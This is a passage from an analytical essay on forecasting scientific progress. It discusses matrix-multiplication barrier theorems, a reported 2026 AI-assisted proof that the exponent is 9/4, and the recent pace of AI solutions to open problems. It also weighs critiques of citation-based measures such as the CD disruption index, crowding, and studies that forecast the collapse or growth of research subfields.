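The 2014 limits apply to Coppersmith and Winograd's calculation, which the 9/4 proof does not use. The 2.258 result uses the simplest version of that calculation, but 2.258 is above the limit of 2.2387 for that version, so neither result contradicts the limits.

The broader barrier of Christandl and colleagues applies to polynomial multiplication but rules out almost nothing there. Multiplying polynomials with *a* coefficients takes 2*a* − 1 multiplications, from which we can recover at least *a* independent ones. The formula then gives a limit of at most 2.56 for *a* = 10 and 2.20 for *a* = 1,000, approaching 2 as *a* grows. The barrier restricts any fixed starting calculation, but the new method uses longer and longer ones.

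Amanov and colleagues then listed the new method's ingredients and the rules for combining them, and proved that no combination can give an exponent below 9/4. They did not know whether ω equals 9/4, but described a condition under which it would.

On 24 November OpenAI published a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that the 111-page paper shows that multiplying two n × n matrices always takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. For million-by-million matrices that is about 16 for every entry of the answer. The best earlier results guaranteed only about 2.5 per entry for matrices of any size. The proof assumes that a faster algorithm exists and uses it repeatedly to shrink a network that tests whether the words in a list are all different, until the network is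 smaller than another theorem allows. The proof checker Lean has verified the value of the exponent.

### Three forecasts compared with the result

The forecast that the laser method was nearly exhausted was correct. From 2014 to 2026 the method improved the exponent by only 0.0017. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) said the 2020 record "marks the end of the line for a method", which was a little early, since four more laser-method records followed. The theorems came 24 years after the plateau began, so they gave no early warning of it, but they did show, twelve years ahead, that it would continue for as long as researchers kept to this method.

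The forecast that progress would stay slow was a false alarm. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had predicted modest gains only for similar techniques, but it was easy to drop that condition because every record since 1986 had come from the laser method. At the average pace since 1990, the exponent would have taken about a thousand years to fall from 2.371 to 2.25. Forecasters had to estimate the chance of a new method separately, because the barriers gave no information about it.

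The belief that the true exponent, ω, equalled 2 was also wrong. Ambainis and colleagues described it as a common conjecture, and IFLScience reported that most experts expected it. There was little evidence for it. Nobody had proved that ω was above 2, but nobody had found an algorithm with an exponent near 2 either. Quanta wrote that opinions on the question "boil down to a sense of how the world should be".

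The error changes how we read the plateau. By 1990 researchers had covered 83% of the distance from 3 to the floor of 2.25, but would have covered only 62% if the floor had been 2. Maier suggests that this explains why the old methods stalled near 2.37, but it can explain only a small part of the stall, since Strassen's 1987 calculation was enough to reach 2.321.

The October 2026 barrier shows how little such a theorem reveals about the problem itself. The 2014 barriers limited only a method, so a forecaster who remembered them would probably have expected another new idea to get past 9/4. That forecast would have been wrong, because no algorithm can get past 9/4. The barrier theorems alone could not distinguish a limit of the method from a limit on every algorithm.

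### How long problems stay open

A forecaster who has no barrier proof to rely on can still use base rates, such as how often long-standing problems get solved. Famous problems are weak evidence of how long a typical one takes, because people remember them partly for taking so long. Fermat's Last Theorem took about 358 years, the four-colour theorem 124 and the Poincaré conjecture about 99.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, gives a better count, based on the 100 open problems that papers mention most often. Mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of them in the six months before December 2026, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 together. The previous record for one year was four. At most 31 in 34 years is less than one a year, while 32 in six months is a rate of 64 a year, at least 70 times as fast. AI did not simply pick off conjectures that a single counterexample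 could refute. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

According to 凤凰网's *矩阵乘法难题被AI破解？* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI put about 4,000 research questions to its model. By late November, its collection of results held 730 manuscripts in 375 series, and the included results took an average of about three hours of computing on the scale of ChatGPT Pro. If each series answers one question, which is only roughly true, the model succeeded about 9% of the time. It left most of the questions open, but a 9% success rate in a few hours is extraordinary by the standards of the previous 34 years.

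### What a problem's age is worth now

Forecasters often use a problem's age to predict how much longer it will stay open. If we have no idea whether we are near the beginning or the end of its life, a problem that has been open for T years has a T/(T + t) chance of staying open for another t years. This rule of thumb is sometimes called the Lindy effect.

In September 2026 the matrix exponent had been open for 57 years, so the rule gave it a 1/58 chance, or 1.7%, of being solved within a year. The Riemann hypothesis, a question about the distribution of prime numbers, dated from 1859, and the rule gave it 0.6%. Both were solved in November. If the two events had been independent, the chance of both happening within a year would have been about one in 10,000, but the same change in AI led to both. Forecasts based on age are therefore likely to fail together, and a forecaster who made a hundred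 of them in 2025 was in effect making one large bet that the way people did mathematics would not change.

A century of failed human attempts shows that a problem is hard for humans, but it is much weaker evidence that the problem is hard for a new kind of solver. Similarly, the counts of rediscovered antibiotics reflected only the bacteria that grow on a plate. For a problem that is still open, whether a strong AI system has seriously attempted it, and how recently, is now a better guide to its difficulty than its age. A 150-year-old problem that no system has tried may be closer to a solution than a five-year-old one that several have failed to solve.

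Forecasters cannot simply replace past solution rates with the late 2026 rate either. Only 68 problems remain on djbinder's list, and at the recent pace they would run out in about 13 months. The number solved each year will then have to fall, even if AI keeps improving. The remaining problems are also likely to be harder on average.

New problems may not fill the gap. Tao (2026), a leading mathematician, wrote in September that good open problems are being mined "in a non-renewable fashion". Anyone can invent more problems, but few of them would teach us much. The number of famous problems solved may therefore plateau within a year or two, which would be only weak evidence that AI had stopped getting better at mathematics.

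Some mathematicians also distinguish between solved problems and progress. In *The End of Mathematics*, Litt (2026) sketched a future in which mathematical progress stalls even though AI is far better than people at mathematics, but stressed that this was not a prediction. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects the 372 papers OpenAI released in October to lead to many new results, some of them practical, once mathematicians understand the ideas in them. If mathematicians are slow to understand them, the number of solved problems could keep rising while uses of the new ideas lag behind.

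In *A beginning for mathematics* (September 2026), Litt expected AI to keep resolving major open questions for another year. This can be checked against the 68 remaining problems in September 2027, if someone first decides how many solutions would confirm the forecast.

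## Crowding and disruption in the citation record

Few fields have a single number to track or a theorem about their limits, but nearly all have a record of which papers cite which. Researchers who study science have used this record to propose two signs of slowing progress. One is crowding, where a field publishes so many papers that attention stays fixed on old ones. The other is falling disruptiveness, where new papers increasingly add to earlier work rather than replace it. Both trends appear across most of science, although researchers disagree about how much of the fall in disruptiveness is real. Neither measure seems to have predicted a stall in a particular field.

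### Why a crowded field might slow down

According to Sobkowicz, the world's output of scientific papers has grown by about 4% a year in the modern era, doubling roughly every 17 years. Chu and Evans (2021) argue in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* that more papers can mean less progress in a very large field, although universities and governments mostly assume the opposite.

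Readers and reviewers who cannot keep up judge a new paper by its relation to famous ones. Authors therefore present their work as an extension of famous papers, and an idea that fits none of them is less likely to find a publisher or readers. New ideas also interfere with one another when many arrive quickly. Chu and Evans compare a field to a sandpile. When grains fall slowly, a single grain can occasionally start an avalanche across the whole pile, but when they fall fast, many small slides disrupt one another and none spreads far.

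From this they derived six predictions about what happens as a field publishes more papers per year, and tested the predictions on 90.6 million papers and 1.8 billion citations from 1960 to 2014, covering 241 subjects.

| Prediction for larger fields | Result |
| --- | --- |
| New citations go disproportionately to the most-cited papers | In electrical engineering, the top 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% at 100,000 |
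| The list of most-cited papers hardly changes | The correlation between one year's top-50 ranking and the next rises from 0.25 at 1,000 papers a year to 0.74 at 100,000 |
| A new paper is less likely ever to join the canon | The chance of ever reaching the top 0.1% falls as more papers appear in the same year |
| Papers that do join it do not rise gradually | The median time to reach the top 0.1% falls from nine years at 1,000 papers a year to under one year at 100,000 |
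| Fewer papers disrupt existing ideas | The share with a positive disruption score falls from 49% at 1,000 papers a year to 13% at 100,000 |
| Highly disruptive papers become rarer | The share that ranks in the top 5% for disruption falls from 8.8% to 0.6% over the same range |

All six predictions held, but some of the results are weaker evidence of slowing than they look. Part of the stability of the top-50 list is probably statistical. A paper that gets five citations one year could easily get three or eight the next, which reshuffles the ranking in a small field. Chance moves a paper with 500 citations by only about 20, so its rank is much steadier.

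The last row gives shares, but the number of highly disruptive papers is higher in larger fields. In a field with 1,000 papers a year, 8.8% is 88 highly disruptive papers, while in a field with 100,000, 0.6% is 600. The larger field produces about seven times as many highly disruptive papers from a hundred times as many publications. The share falls steeply, much as research productivity does, but progress need not have slowed.

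Fields also get older as they grow, so age could be responsible. When Chu and Evans compared each field with itself over time and allowed for the calendar year, a tenfold increase in papers raised the top-50 correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. Size still seems to matter, but going from 1,000 papers to 100,000 would add only about 0.18, compared with 0.49 in the table's raw figures.

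### The CD index

The disruption scores in that table come from a measure related to the CD index, which Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced in 2017. If a paper makes earlier work obsolete, later authors should cite it without citing the papers it was built on. If it strengthens earlier work, they should cite both. The formula is:

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references. B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references. R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper. Researchers usually count later papers for five years after publication. The score runs from −1 (fully consolidating) to 1 (fully disruptive).

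The table gives invented counts for one paper, followed by two ways in which its score could change without any change in its content.

| Situation | F | B | R | CD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete data | 40 | 20 | 140 | 0.10 |
| Later authors write longer reference lists, and 200 more of them cite one of its references | 40 | 20 | 340 | 0.05 |
| The database has lost the paper's own reference list | 60 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

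James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62 on the index, since biologists had little reason to keep citing the models it replaced. Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham's 1965 method for calculating electronic structure scores −0.22, since it builds on an existing theorem. Both papers led to Nobel prizes. David Baltimore's 1970 discovery of an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA scores −0.55, although it contradicted the common belief that genetic information flows only from DNA to RNA. The index measures how people cite a paper, which can differ from how much the paper changed their minds.

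*Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2023) applied the index to 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. Between 1945 and 2010 the average score of papers fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to zero in the physical sciences. Between 1980 and 2010 the average for drug and medical patents fell from 0.38 to 0.03. In titles, verbs such as "produce" and "determine" gave way to verbs such as "improve" and "enhance". But the number of highly disruptive papers stayed almost constant, so the average fell mainly because a growing number of papers disrupted very little.

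### Papers without references

Any paper with no recorded references automatically scores 1 if anyone cites it, as in the last row of the example. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found that a bug in plotting software had hidden 972,161 papers with this score from the published charts. When they removed these papers from the data, the decline almost disappeared. The decline for patents shrank substantially. They then checked 100 papers that a similar database listed as having no references, and found references in the original documents of 93. They attribute most of the decline to databases getting better at recording references.

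The original team, Park, Leahey and Funk, replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) that the critics' main database contained nearly three times as many papers without references as their own database did. About 20% of the entries they could classify were non-research items, including editorials, obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and 26 Dr. Seuss books. The share of such material fell from 40% in 1945 to 8% in 2010, which could produce the critics' pattern by itself. Of the 100 papers the critics had checked, 48 were also in the original team's database, which recorded the references of 45 of them correctly.

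This is a good reply about the critics' database, but it doesn't resolve the problem in the original data. Papers with a score of 1 made up 4.3% of those data, so they add about 0.043 to the average. Park and colleagues report an average score of 0.040. The other 96% of papers must therefore average roughly zero, and the few per cent with the top score very strongly influence the curve.

Park and colleagues also found a decline after removing every paper without references. The average paper dropped by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010, more than half the rise in team size on the same scale. However, most papers score close to zero, so a tiny change in score moves a paper past many others. Critics had already made this objection to percentiles in an earlier study of the index. A regression on the original data that adjusted separately for papers without references showed a fall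 of 0.082, close to the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one. This is stronger evidence, though it depends on the regression correctly accounting for every other change in citation habits.

The patent data had a similar gap. The records start in 1976, so the earliest patents appear to have fewer predecessors than they really had. When Jeffrey Macher and colleagues restored the missing references in 2024, the decline was much smaller, and highly disruptive patents became more common after 2008, especially in information technology. *Towards Measuring Disruptive Innovation Across Countries* (2026) warns that incomplete citation coverage can bias disruption scores. With American patent citations only, US inventors appear less disruptive than inventors in Europe and East Asia.

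### Longer reference lists

Even with perfect records, the index would drift towards zero as authors cite more. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2023), in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*, report that the average paper had 9 references in the 1960s and 23 in the 2000s. If each later paper cites more widely, R grows faster than F and B. The top of the fraction cannot grow faster than F and B, so the score shrinks. In the example, this halved the score from 0.10 to 0.05. They also built artificial citation networks in which nothing about innovation changed, and the score fell when reference lists grew but stayed stable otherwise.

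Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, compared ordinary articles published in the journal PNAS from 2011 to 2015 with longer online ones that were otherwise nearly identical. They took the difference in disruption scores as evidence that long reference lists lower the index. They also analysed 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015, controlling for the number of references and citations, and found a trend "at the level of noise".

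One response is to leave R out of the formula. The score in the example would be 20/60, or 0.33, however many other papers cited the references. Park and colleagues report that this version also falls over time, but stays flat in networks where they shuffled the citations at random. Petersen's group objects that this version has its own bias, because authors increasingly cite themselves and so tend to cite both a paper and its predecessors.

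In February 2026 Wu, Wu and colleagues, a group of defenders of the decline finding that includes Park, Leahey and Funk, published *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*, an inventory of 105 studies, most of which report a decline. They stress that several of these studies use no citations. One measured the text of American patents and found that their disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Others compared car models, mobile phones, Brazilian dance music and Japanese woodblock prints. Wu and colleagues also argue that the data used by Petersen's group start too late, after the steepest part of the fall, and exclude papers with fewer than ten references, which may be the most disruptive.

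The count of 105 overstates the evidence, since many of the studies apply the same index to overlapping databases and so share its faults. The inventory even describes the critique by Holst and colleagues as finding a decline, based on a regression in its supplement. Some of the non-citation studies may also have a version of the missing-reference problem, since the first phones in a data set, for example, have no predecessors to resemble and so tend to look original. The evidence from patent text is harder to explain away. Some decline in disruptiveness is probably real, but its size is very uncertain, and it may be close to zero for papers published since the mid-1990s.

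### New ideas travel less far

Research published in 2026 examines how far a new idea spreads from the field where it began. X-ray crystallography, for example, started in physics and later helped biologists work out the structure of DNA. If such transfers became rarer, science could become less useful even if the rate of discovery stayed the same.

Berkes and Gaetani (2026), in *The Decline in the Transmission of Scientific Ideas*, searched the abstracts of biomedical papers for new terms, such as "immunodeficiency virus" in 1986. For each term, they measured how much the papers that adopted it within ten years differed in meaning from those that introduced it. Terms introduced in 2009 spread about half a standard deviation less broadly than terms introduced in 1980. Biomedical papers in general had not become more alike, because the difference rose slightly over time when the researchers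 replaced the real adopters with other papers from the same subjects and years.

One proposed explanation is technical language. Ordinary words make an idea easier for outsiders to understand, while specialist terms are more precise. As ideas rest on more earlier work, simple wording loses more of their content, and the people whose opinions matter most for a scientist's career usually work in the same field. The data fit this explanation. New terms increasingly come from highly specialised authors, whose abstracts contain fewer common words. Terms introduced in plainer language also spread further, even after controlling for features of the idea. But this evidence is observational, and some ideas may need technical words because they have few uses elsewhere.

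Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The conservative turn in science*, found a similar pattern in 816 million citations. In the 1960s, about half or more of the citations in a typical subfield linked papers with no subfield in common. By 2025 the share had fallen to between 20% and 30%, as citations between papers with partly overlapping subfields took their place. Larger subfields also tended to cite work in fields closer to their own. Some of this shift may come from how papers are labelled. The database assigns each paper up to three topics, and two papers can overlap partly only if both have at least two subfields. If older papers received fewer labels, they would seem to cite more distant work. But the average distance in meaning between citing and cited fields also fell, which supports the main finding.

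### Have these measures picked out a field in advance?

A decline across all of science is very weak evidence about any one programme. In the earlier calculation, a signal that appeared in 60% of bottlenecks and 20% of other slowdowns raised the probability of a bottleneck from 10% to 25%. A signal that appears in every field would leave it at 10%. Park and colleagues found a decline of at least 78% in every broad category they examined, and took the similarity as evidence against the idea that each field is using up its own easy discoveries.

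Between 1980 and 2010 the average disruption score of computing and communications patents fell from 0.30 to 0.06, and that of drug patents fell from 0.38 to 0.03. A forecaster who relied on this score would have expected trouble in both industries. Over those decades the number of new drugs per research dollar did keep halving, but the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling.

The scores of papers also fell at the wrong time to serve as a warning. They fell fastest in the first decades after 1945, which few people would call a stagnant period for science. Another proposed measure has the same problem. In *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress*, Kedrick, Yang and colleagues (2025) identified papers that link two concepts in a way that exposes an unexplored area between them. The share of such papers has fallen since about 1930, a period that includes the development of antibiotics,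 the transistor and molecular biology. These papers also receive fewer citations than others in their first five years but more over twenty, so a citation measure with a short window will tend to undervalue them.

Artificial intelligence is the clearest test because its progress changed so sharply. It was one of the ten largest subjects in Chu and Evans's data, which end in 2014, so a forecaster who relied on crowding at that time would have listed it among the fields most at risk of stalling. Within two years, neural networks had transformed translation and the game of Go. Wu and colleagues report that one study of 646,100 AI papers found that their disruptiveness fell steadily from 1950 to a low in 2014, just as the field took off, and then rose. The standard disruptiveness score needs five years of later citations, so nobody could have calculated the full 2014 figure before 2019.

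Other measures of the same field give different results. A study based on the content of AI papers reported a decline through 2023, and a study of AI patents up to 2020 concluded that the technology had entered a phase of consolidation. Both were false alarms if read as forecasts of slower progress in AI, since consolidating good ideas can produce very rapid progress.

Disruptiveness may mostly indicate a field's age. The inventory includes a study of 175 research fields, which found that disruptiveness scores were highest when a field was new and fell as it matured. Scores have risen in fetal surgery, which is young. Wu and colleagues reasonably take such exceptions as evidence against a purely mechanical decline, but the exceptions are less useful to a forecaster. Every successful field gets older, and its age does not tell us when it will stall. A more promising method would compare fields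 of the same age and size and identify those with unusually low scores. Sobkowicz writes that validated early-warning indicators do not yet exist for science as a whole.

### Does crowding cause a slowdown or follow success?

A field may grow because researchers try several approaches and one proves fruitful, which attracts people and money. Most new papers then cite the same few founding works because those works are useful, and the most-cited list stops changing. On this account, a fixed canon is a sign of past and possibly continuing success. Chu and Evans, in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, admit that their analysis cannot rule this out directly, but they doubt that one early canon could be the best basis for a field's work for many decades.

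Their best evidence that crowding has an effect of its own comes from comparing the same authors over time. When electrical engineering was ten times larger, the same author's citations were about two percentage points more likely to go to a paper in the top 1%. The size of the field in the current year mattered 16 to 30 times as much as its size when the author entered it, so experienced researchers had changed their citing habits as well. This is good evidence that crowding affects what people cite, but not that it slows discovery.

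Chu and Evans themselves mention a counterexample, molecular biology. The same paper has been the field's most cited every year since 1982, yet they agree that the field has hardly been stagnant. The paper, by Marion Bradford, describes a quick way to measure the amount of protein in a sample. Biologists cite it because they use the method, so its top ranking is a poor guide to whether their theories are changing.

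Topics in computer science have also narrowed as the field has advanced. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) compares the words and technical terms in pairs of papers from 2015 to 2025. Topic diversity stayed flat in physics and mathematics but fell almost linearly in computer science. The fall started years before chatbots could have influenced how people write, and it coincided with a decade of very fast progress in AI. The most likely explanation is that researchers moved towards methods that were working. The narrowing may still slow progress later if those methods stop improving and few people have kept working on alternatives.

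To separate cause from effect, researchers would need to study fields that grew for reasons unrelated to their results, as fusion did when the oil crises raised its budget. If crowding slows discovery, such fields should afterwards advance less per researcher than similar fields that stayed small, on a measure not based on citations.

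## Forecasting the collapse of research subfields

To test whether a citation measure gives useful warnings, researchers need to follow many fields and check whether the measure changes before some of them decline. Kang, Danziger and colleagues (2025), in *Limited diffusion of scientific knowledge forecasts collapse*, did this for 28,504 biomedical subfields. Subfields cited mostly by people close to the original researchers were more likely to suffer a sudden fall in citations. The effect is too weak to identify which subfields will lose citations, and citations can fall for reasons other than a stall.

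### Measuring diffusion and collapse

Kang and colleagues compare overrated research to a market bubble. They reason that if an idea is popular mainly within one circle, few outsiders have tested it, so its popularity may exceed its value. They checked this in five steps.

1. *Define the subfields.* Each subfield starts from one paper that a leading American life scientist published between 1970 and 2002. The search software of PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers, then picks out the papers most similar to it. The median subfield has 102 papers, and all the subfields together have about 1.9 million.
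2. *Map the papers.* A machine-learning program gave more than 26 million papers a position in a "scientific" space, where papers with similar subject keywords lie close together. It did the same in a "social" space, where papers lie close together if their authors work with one another or share collaborators.
3. *Measure diffusion.* For each year, the researchers found the papers from that year and the year before that cited the subfield. They averaged the distances between the citing and the cited papers, separately in each space. This average is the diffusion index. A low value in the social space means that the citations come mostly from the original authors' own network.
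4. *Identify collapses.* They compared each year's citations with those of two years earlier and marked the most extreme drops.
5. *Relate the two.* They tested whether low diffusion in one year went with a higher risk of collapse in the next.

The distance between two papers is one minus the cosine of the angle between their positions, so it is 0 for papers that point in the same direction and 1 for papers at right angles. For example, a 2001 paper on regrowing heart muscle and a 2013 review that cites it share only 13% of their keywords, but the distance between them is only about 0.16 because their different keywords tend to appear in the same kinds of papers.

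A subfield counts as collapsed if its two-year change in citations is more than 2.64 standard deviations below its own historical average and its later changes are also below average. If the average change is +4 and the standard deviation is 10, the cutoff is a loss of about 22 citations in two years. For a subfield that had been receiving 150 citations a year, that is a fall of about 15%, so a collapsed subfield has not necessarily disappeared.

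The researchers set the main cutoff to mark the worst 0.5% of changes. By this standard, 4,480 subfields, or 15.7%, had collapsed by 2019. Stricter cutoffs of 0.25% and 0.1% gave 2,297 and 918 collapsed subfields. These counts depend largely on the chosen cutoffs, so they don't measure how often research subfields fail.

### Heart stem cells and cancer immunotherapy

Kang and colleagues illustrate the index with two famous papers. One, published by Piero Anversa's group in 2002, reported signs that the human heart contains many stem cells, which raised hopes of repairing hearts after heart attacks. It had received 887 citations by the end of 2019, 55% of them in its first five years. Other laboratories could not reproduce early findings in the field. In 2018 Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital recommended retracting more than 30 of the group's papers because of falsified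 or fabricated data.

The other paper, published in 2000 by a team that included Tasuku Honjo, described a molecule that switches off immune cells by acting on a receptor called PD-1. Drugs that block this signal are now standard treatments for several cancers. The paper had 2,469 citations by the end of 2019, but only 12% came in its first five years. Over time, the citing papers came from increasingly distant subjects and research groups. The correlation between distance and time was about 0.48, compared with close to zero for the heart paper.

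These cases show what the index measures, but they are weak evidence that it works. The researchers chose them knowing the outcomes, and the correlations use citations up to 2019, so they do not show what an observer in 2005 would have seen.

### How much the warning is worth

The evidence from all the subfields is stronger. The researchers grouped subfields by their social diffusion compared with others of the same age in the same year, then estimated what share would avoid collapse until age 20:

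| Social diffusion | Share that had not collapsed by age 20 |
| --- | --- |
| Lowest 10% | 77.5% |
| Middle 80% | 86.3% |
| Highest 10% | 90.9% |

After adjustment for age, size, growth and citation history, the odds of collapse in the next year were 74% higher (95% confidence interval 44% to 111%) for subfields one standard deviation below the average in social diffusion than for those one standard deviation above it.

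The 74% increase in the odds applies to a small risk. Suppose a widely diffused subfield has a 1% chance of collapsing next year. Its odds are 1 to 99, or 0.0101. A subfield with low diffusion would have odds 1.74 times as high, or 0.0176, which is a probability of 1.7%. About 17 of 1,000 such subfields would collapse within the year. The average yearly risk in the data is even lower, at roughly 0.3 to 0.4%.

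Over twenty years the signal is more useful. If each of 1,000 subfields stayed in its group, which is a simplification, around 141 would collapse by age 20. A forecaster who warned about the 100 with the lowest diffusion would be right about 22 or 23 of them, compared with 14 for a random choice, but would miss more than 80% of the collapses. A funder might reasonably respond to such a warning by paying for an independent replication.

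The lead time is also short. A collapse in 2010 means that citations in 2010 were far below those in 2008, but the diffusion index used to predict it covers papers from 2008 and 2009, when part of the fall may already have happened. Kang and colleagues say that researchers can anticipate collapses years ahead, but a one-year lag cannot establish this. The differences by age 20 do suggest that low diffusion can persist for a long time.

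Recent popularity seems to be a much stronger predictor. In the same model, if two subfields have the same total citations but one has received twice as many in the past two years, its odds of collapse are nearly seven times as high. This is partly built into the measure, since a subfield has to be popular before its popularity can fall far. Every version of the model in the main results includes diffusion, so it is unclear how much diffusion adds to a forecast based on citation counts alone. A published retraction made no detectable difference to the risk of collapse.

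### Would the index work on new data?

Kang and colleagues fitted their models to the whole period from 1970 to 2019 and did not test them on held-out subfields or years. "Forecasts" in the title therefore means that low diffusion came before collapse in the data used to fit the models, which is a weaker result than predicting collapses outside that data.

The index also contains some hindsight, because the program learned the positions of papers from everything published up to 2019. The distance between two papers from 1995 therefore depends partly on who worked with whom afterwards. If researchers in a collapsed subfield later stopped finding new collaborators, their earlier citations might look more insular than they did at the time. Someone could test this by training the program only on papers published before a given year and forecasting the years that followed.

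In the study's preprint, *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse* (2023), Kang, Danziger and colleagues checked their results by redrawing the subfield boundaries in three ways and repeating the analysis. The figures below convert their estimates into the increase in the odds of collapse for the same two-standard-deviation fall in diffusion.

| How they drew the subfields | Social diffusion | Scientific diffusion |
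| --- | --- | --- |
| PubMed's similar papers (main analysis) | 74% | 50% |
| Closest papers in the scientific space | 27% | 68% |
| The same, with twice as many papers | 43% | 78% |
| Each paper in one subfield only | 39% | 44% |

Low diffusion was associated with a higher risk of collapse in every analysis, which is good evidence that the link does not depend on one definition. But the 74% figure is the highest of the four estimates for social diffusion, and Kang and colleagues' conclusion that social diffusion matters more than scientific diffusion holds only in the main analysis.

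They argue that social diffusion matters because close colleagues share methods and assumptions, which makes their findings less likely to hold up elsewhere. *The Structure of Knowledge Diffusion in Sciences and Consequences* (Kang, 2024) offers some support from clinical trials. Researchers who were close in the social space got more similar trial results, and distant researchers were more likely to challenge statistically significant findings. This makes the explanation plausible, but it does not show that failed replications caused the collapses.

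The subfields all grew out of papers by leading scientists, so the results may not apply to other subfields. Even within this group, collapse was more common where those scientists had written a larger share of the papers. The estimated chance was about 16% where they had written 15%, the average share, and about 20% where they had written 40%.

### Grants and late entrants

Of the subfields that collapsed, 83% later had papers that acknowledged new grants, with a median of six new grants by the end of 2019. When Kang and colleagues assigned each paper to only one subfield, these figures fell to 68% and two. They extended the trend from the years before the collapse and found that new grants would have reached zero about three years after it. They conclude that funders were slow to react.

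That benchmark is weak, because the curve they fitted was bound to reach zero once it had turned down. Some grants may also have been awarded before the collapse and acknowledged only later. New grants peaked on average about seven years before the collapse, so funders seem to have started losing interest long before citations fell sharply. The loss of money may also have contributed to the loss of citations, as in the fusion programme, where a smaller budget delayed the machines that might have revived it.

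Researchers who published in a subfield in the year it collapsed or the two years before later published less than those who had entered earlier, by an average of about 3.0 papers over the next five years and 4.8 over ten. Joining a subfield just before it collapses may therefore damage a career. But early entrants were probably more senior, with larger laboratories, and would have published more anyway. A fairer comparison would include late entrants to subfields that did not collapse.

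### Forecasting growth

Forecasters have had more success with rapid growth. Klavans, Boyack and Murdick (2020), in *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research*, grouped tens of millions of papers into about 100,000 research communities using the citations between them. They tried to predict which communities would grow exceptionally over the next three years, defined as an increase of at least 8% a year in a community's share of the world's papers, measured from its previous peak.

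They tested ten indicators and kept four. Each is on a standardised scale, so the weights are comparable.

| Indicator | Weight |
| --- | --- |
| How recent the community's papers are | 0.473 |
| How recently its share of the world's papers peaked | 0.292 |
| How many of its papers appeared in the top 250 journals | 0.113 |
| Whether its authors have shifted towards citing newer work | 0.100 |

The researchers borrowed their standard of accuracy from weather forecasting. They divided the number of hits by the total of hits, false alarms and misses, and aimed for at least 25%. A forecaster who is right in one of every three storm warnings and misses half of the storms scores 25%, which is roughly what meteorologists achieve three days ahead.

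In the forecasts made for 2014, six of nine broad fields met the standard. Computing did well, with 43% of the forecasts correct and 65% of the fast-growing communities identified. The field that included politics, law and economics did worst, at 20% and 30%. Across all nine fields, about 35% of the forecasts were correct. Only 3.8% of the communities grew that fast, so the forecasts were about nine times as accurate as random guesses. Warnings of collapse based on the lowest 10% of social diffusion were only about 1.6 times as accurate as random guesses, though the comparison is loose because the time spans and definitions differ.

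Klavans and colleagues defined the communities with data up to 2012 and forecast from later years, so this was closer to a real forecast than the collapse study. But they scored the 2014 forecasts using weights calculated from the 2013 forecasts and those same 2014 forecasts. They also set the number of forecasts at one and a half times the number of communities that turned out to grow, which nobody could have known in advance. The method met the standard only for communities with at least 20 papers a year.

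The definition of growth also makes some cases easy to forecast. A community at its peak needs to increase its share by about 26% in three years to qualify. One that peaked six years earlier has to reach twice its old peak share, because the 8% a year applies to all nine years. As these thresholds would suggest, 18% of the communities at their peak in 2013 qualified, compared with only 4 of the 13,150 that had peaked at least six years earlier. *Forecasting Conceptual Diffusion in Science* (2026), a study of quantum computing, warns that tools which rely on a topic's own persistence can overlook new ideas that are not yet well established.

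Revivals are uncommon in any given year. As a rough base rate, 3.9% of communities whose share had peaked more than five years earlier reached a new peak in the following year, compared with 31% of those currently at their peak.

Klavans and colleagues also published ten forecasts from 2018 for artificial intelligence, including generative adversarial networks (which create realistic images) and few-shot learning (learning from a handful of examples). They promised to score them once they had data up to 2021. Gracia (2026), in *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, looked for the scores and found none. The closest thing to a proper test in Gracia's survey was by Khanbayov and Kurban, who fixed their criteria using data from 2017 to 2021 and checked them on data from 2023 to 2025. Of their forecasts of emerging topics, 27% were correct, twice the base rate of 13.5%.

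Decline is harder to forecast partly because people have studied it less. Klavans and colleagues wrote that they had no indicators of when a community is about to decline, and suggested studying who joins and leaves it. Base rates for decline also change quickly. Gracia tracked topics in PubMed and found that 9.4% shrank by at least 30% in about three years. The share rose from 3.6% for topics tracked from 2017 to 15.8% for those tracked from 2022, perhaps partly because pandemic research was winding down. A forecaster who used the 2017 rate in 2022 would have expected less than a quarter of the declines that happened.

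### When attention falls for good reasons

The main objection to using these studies to predict stalls is that they forecast attention rather than progress. Researchers may stop citing a subfield because its ideas failed, because its problem is solved, or because they found better problems to work on.

Hepatitis C is a good example of a solved problem. According to Gracia, treatment in 2011 took about a year and cured roughly half of patients. In 2013, trials of sofosbuvir reported cure rates above 90% after twelve weeks of tablets. Researchers then had much less reason to cite work on making the old treatment slightly better. A forecaster could have correctly predicted a fall in those citations, but cutting funding for hepatitis C research in 2010 on that basis would have been a mistake.

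A research subfield can shrink because its researchers move to a better subject. In 2004, physicists found a practical way to make graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, and many researchers moved to it from related communities, including those studying carbon nanotubes. Klavans and colleagues report that many of the older communities then began to shrink. The researchers had taken their skills and equipment with them, so this decline was part of the progress of graphene research.

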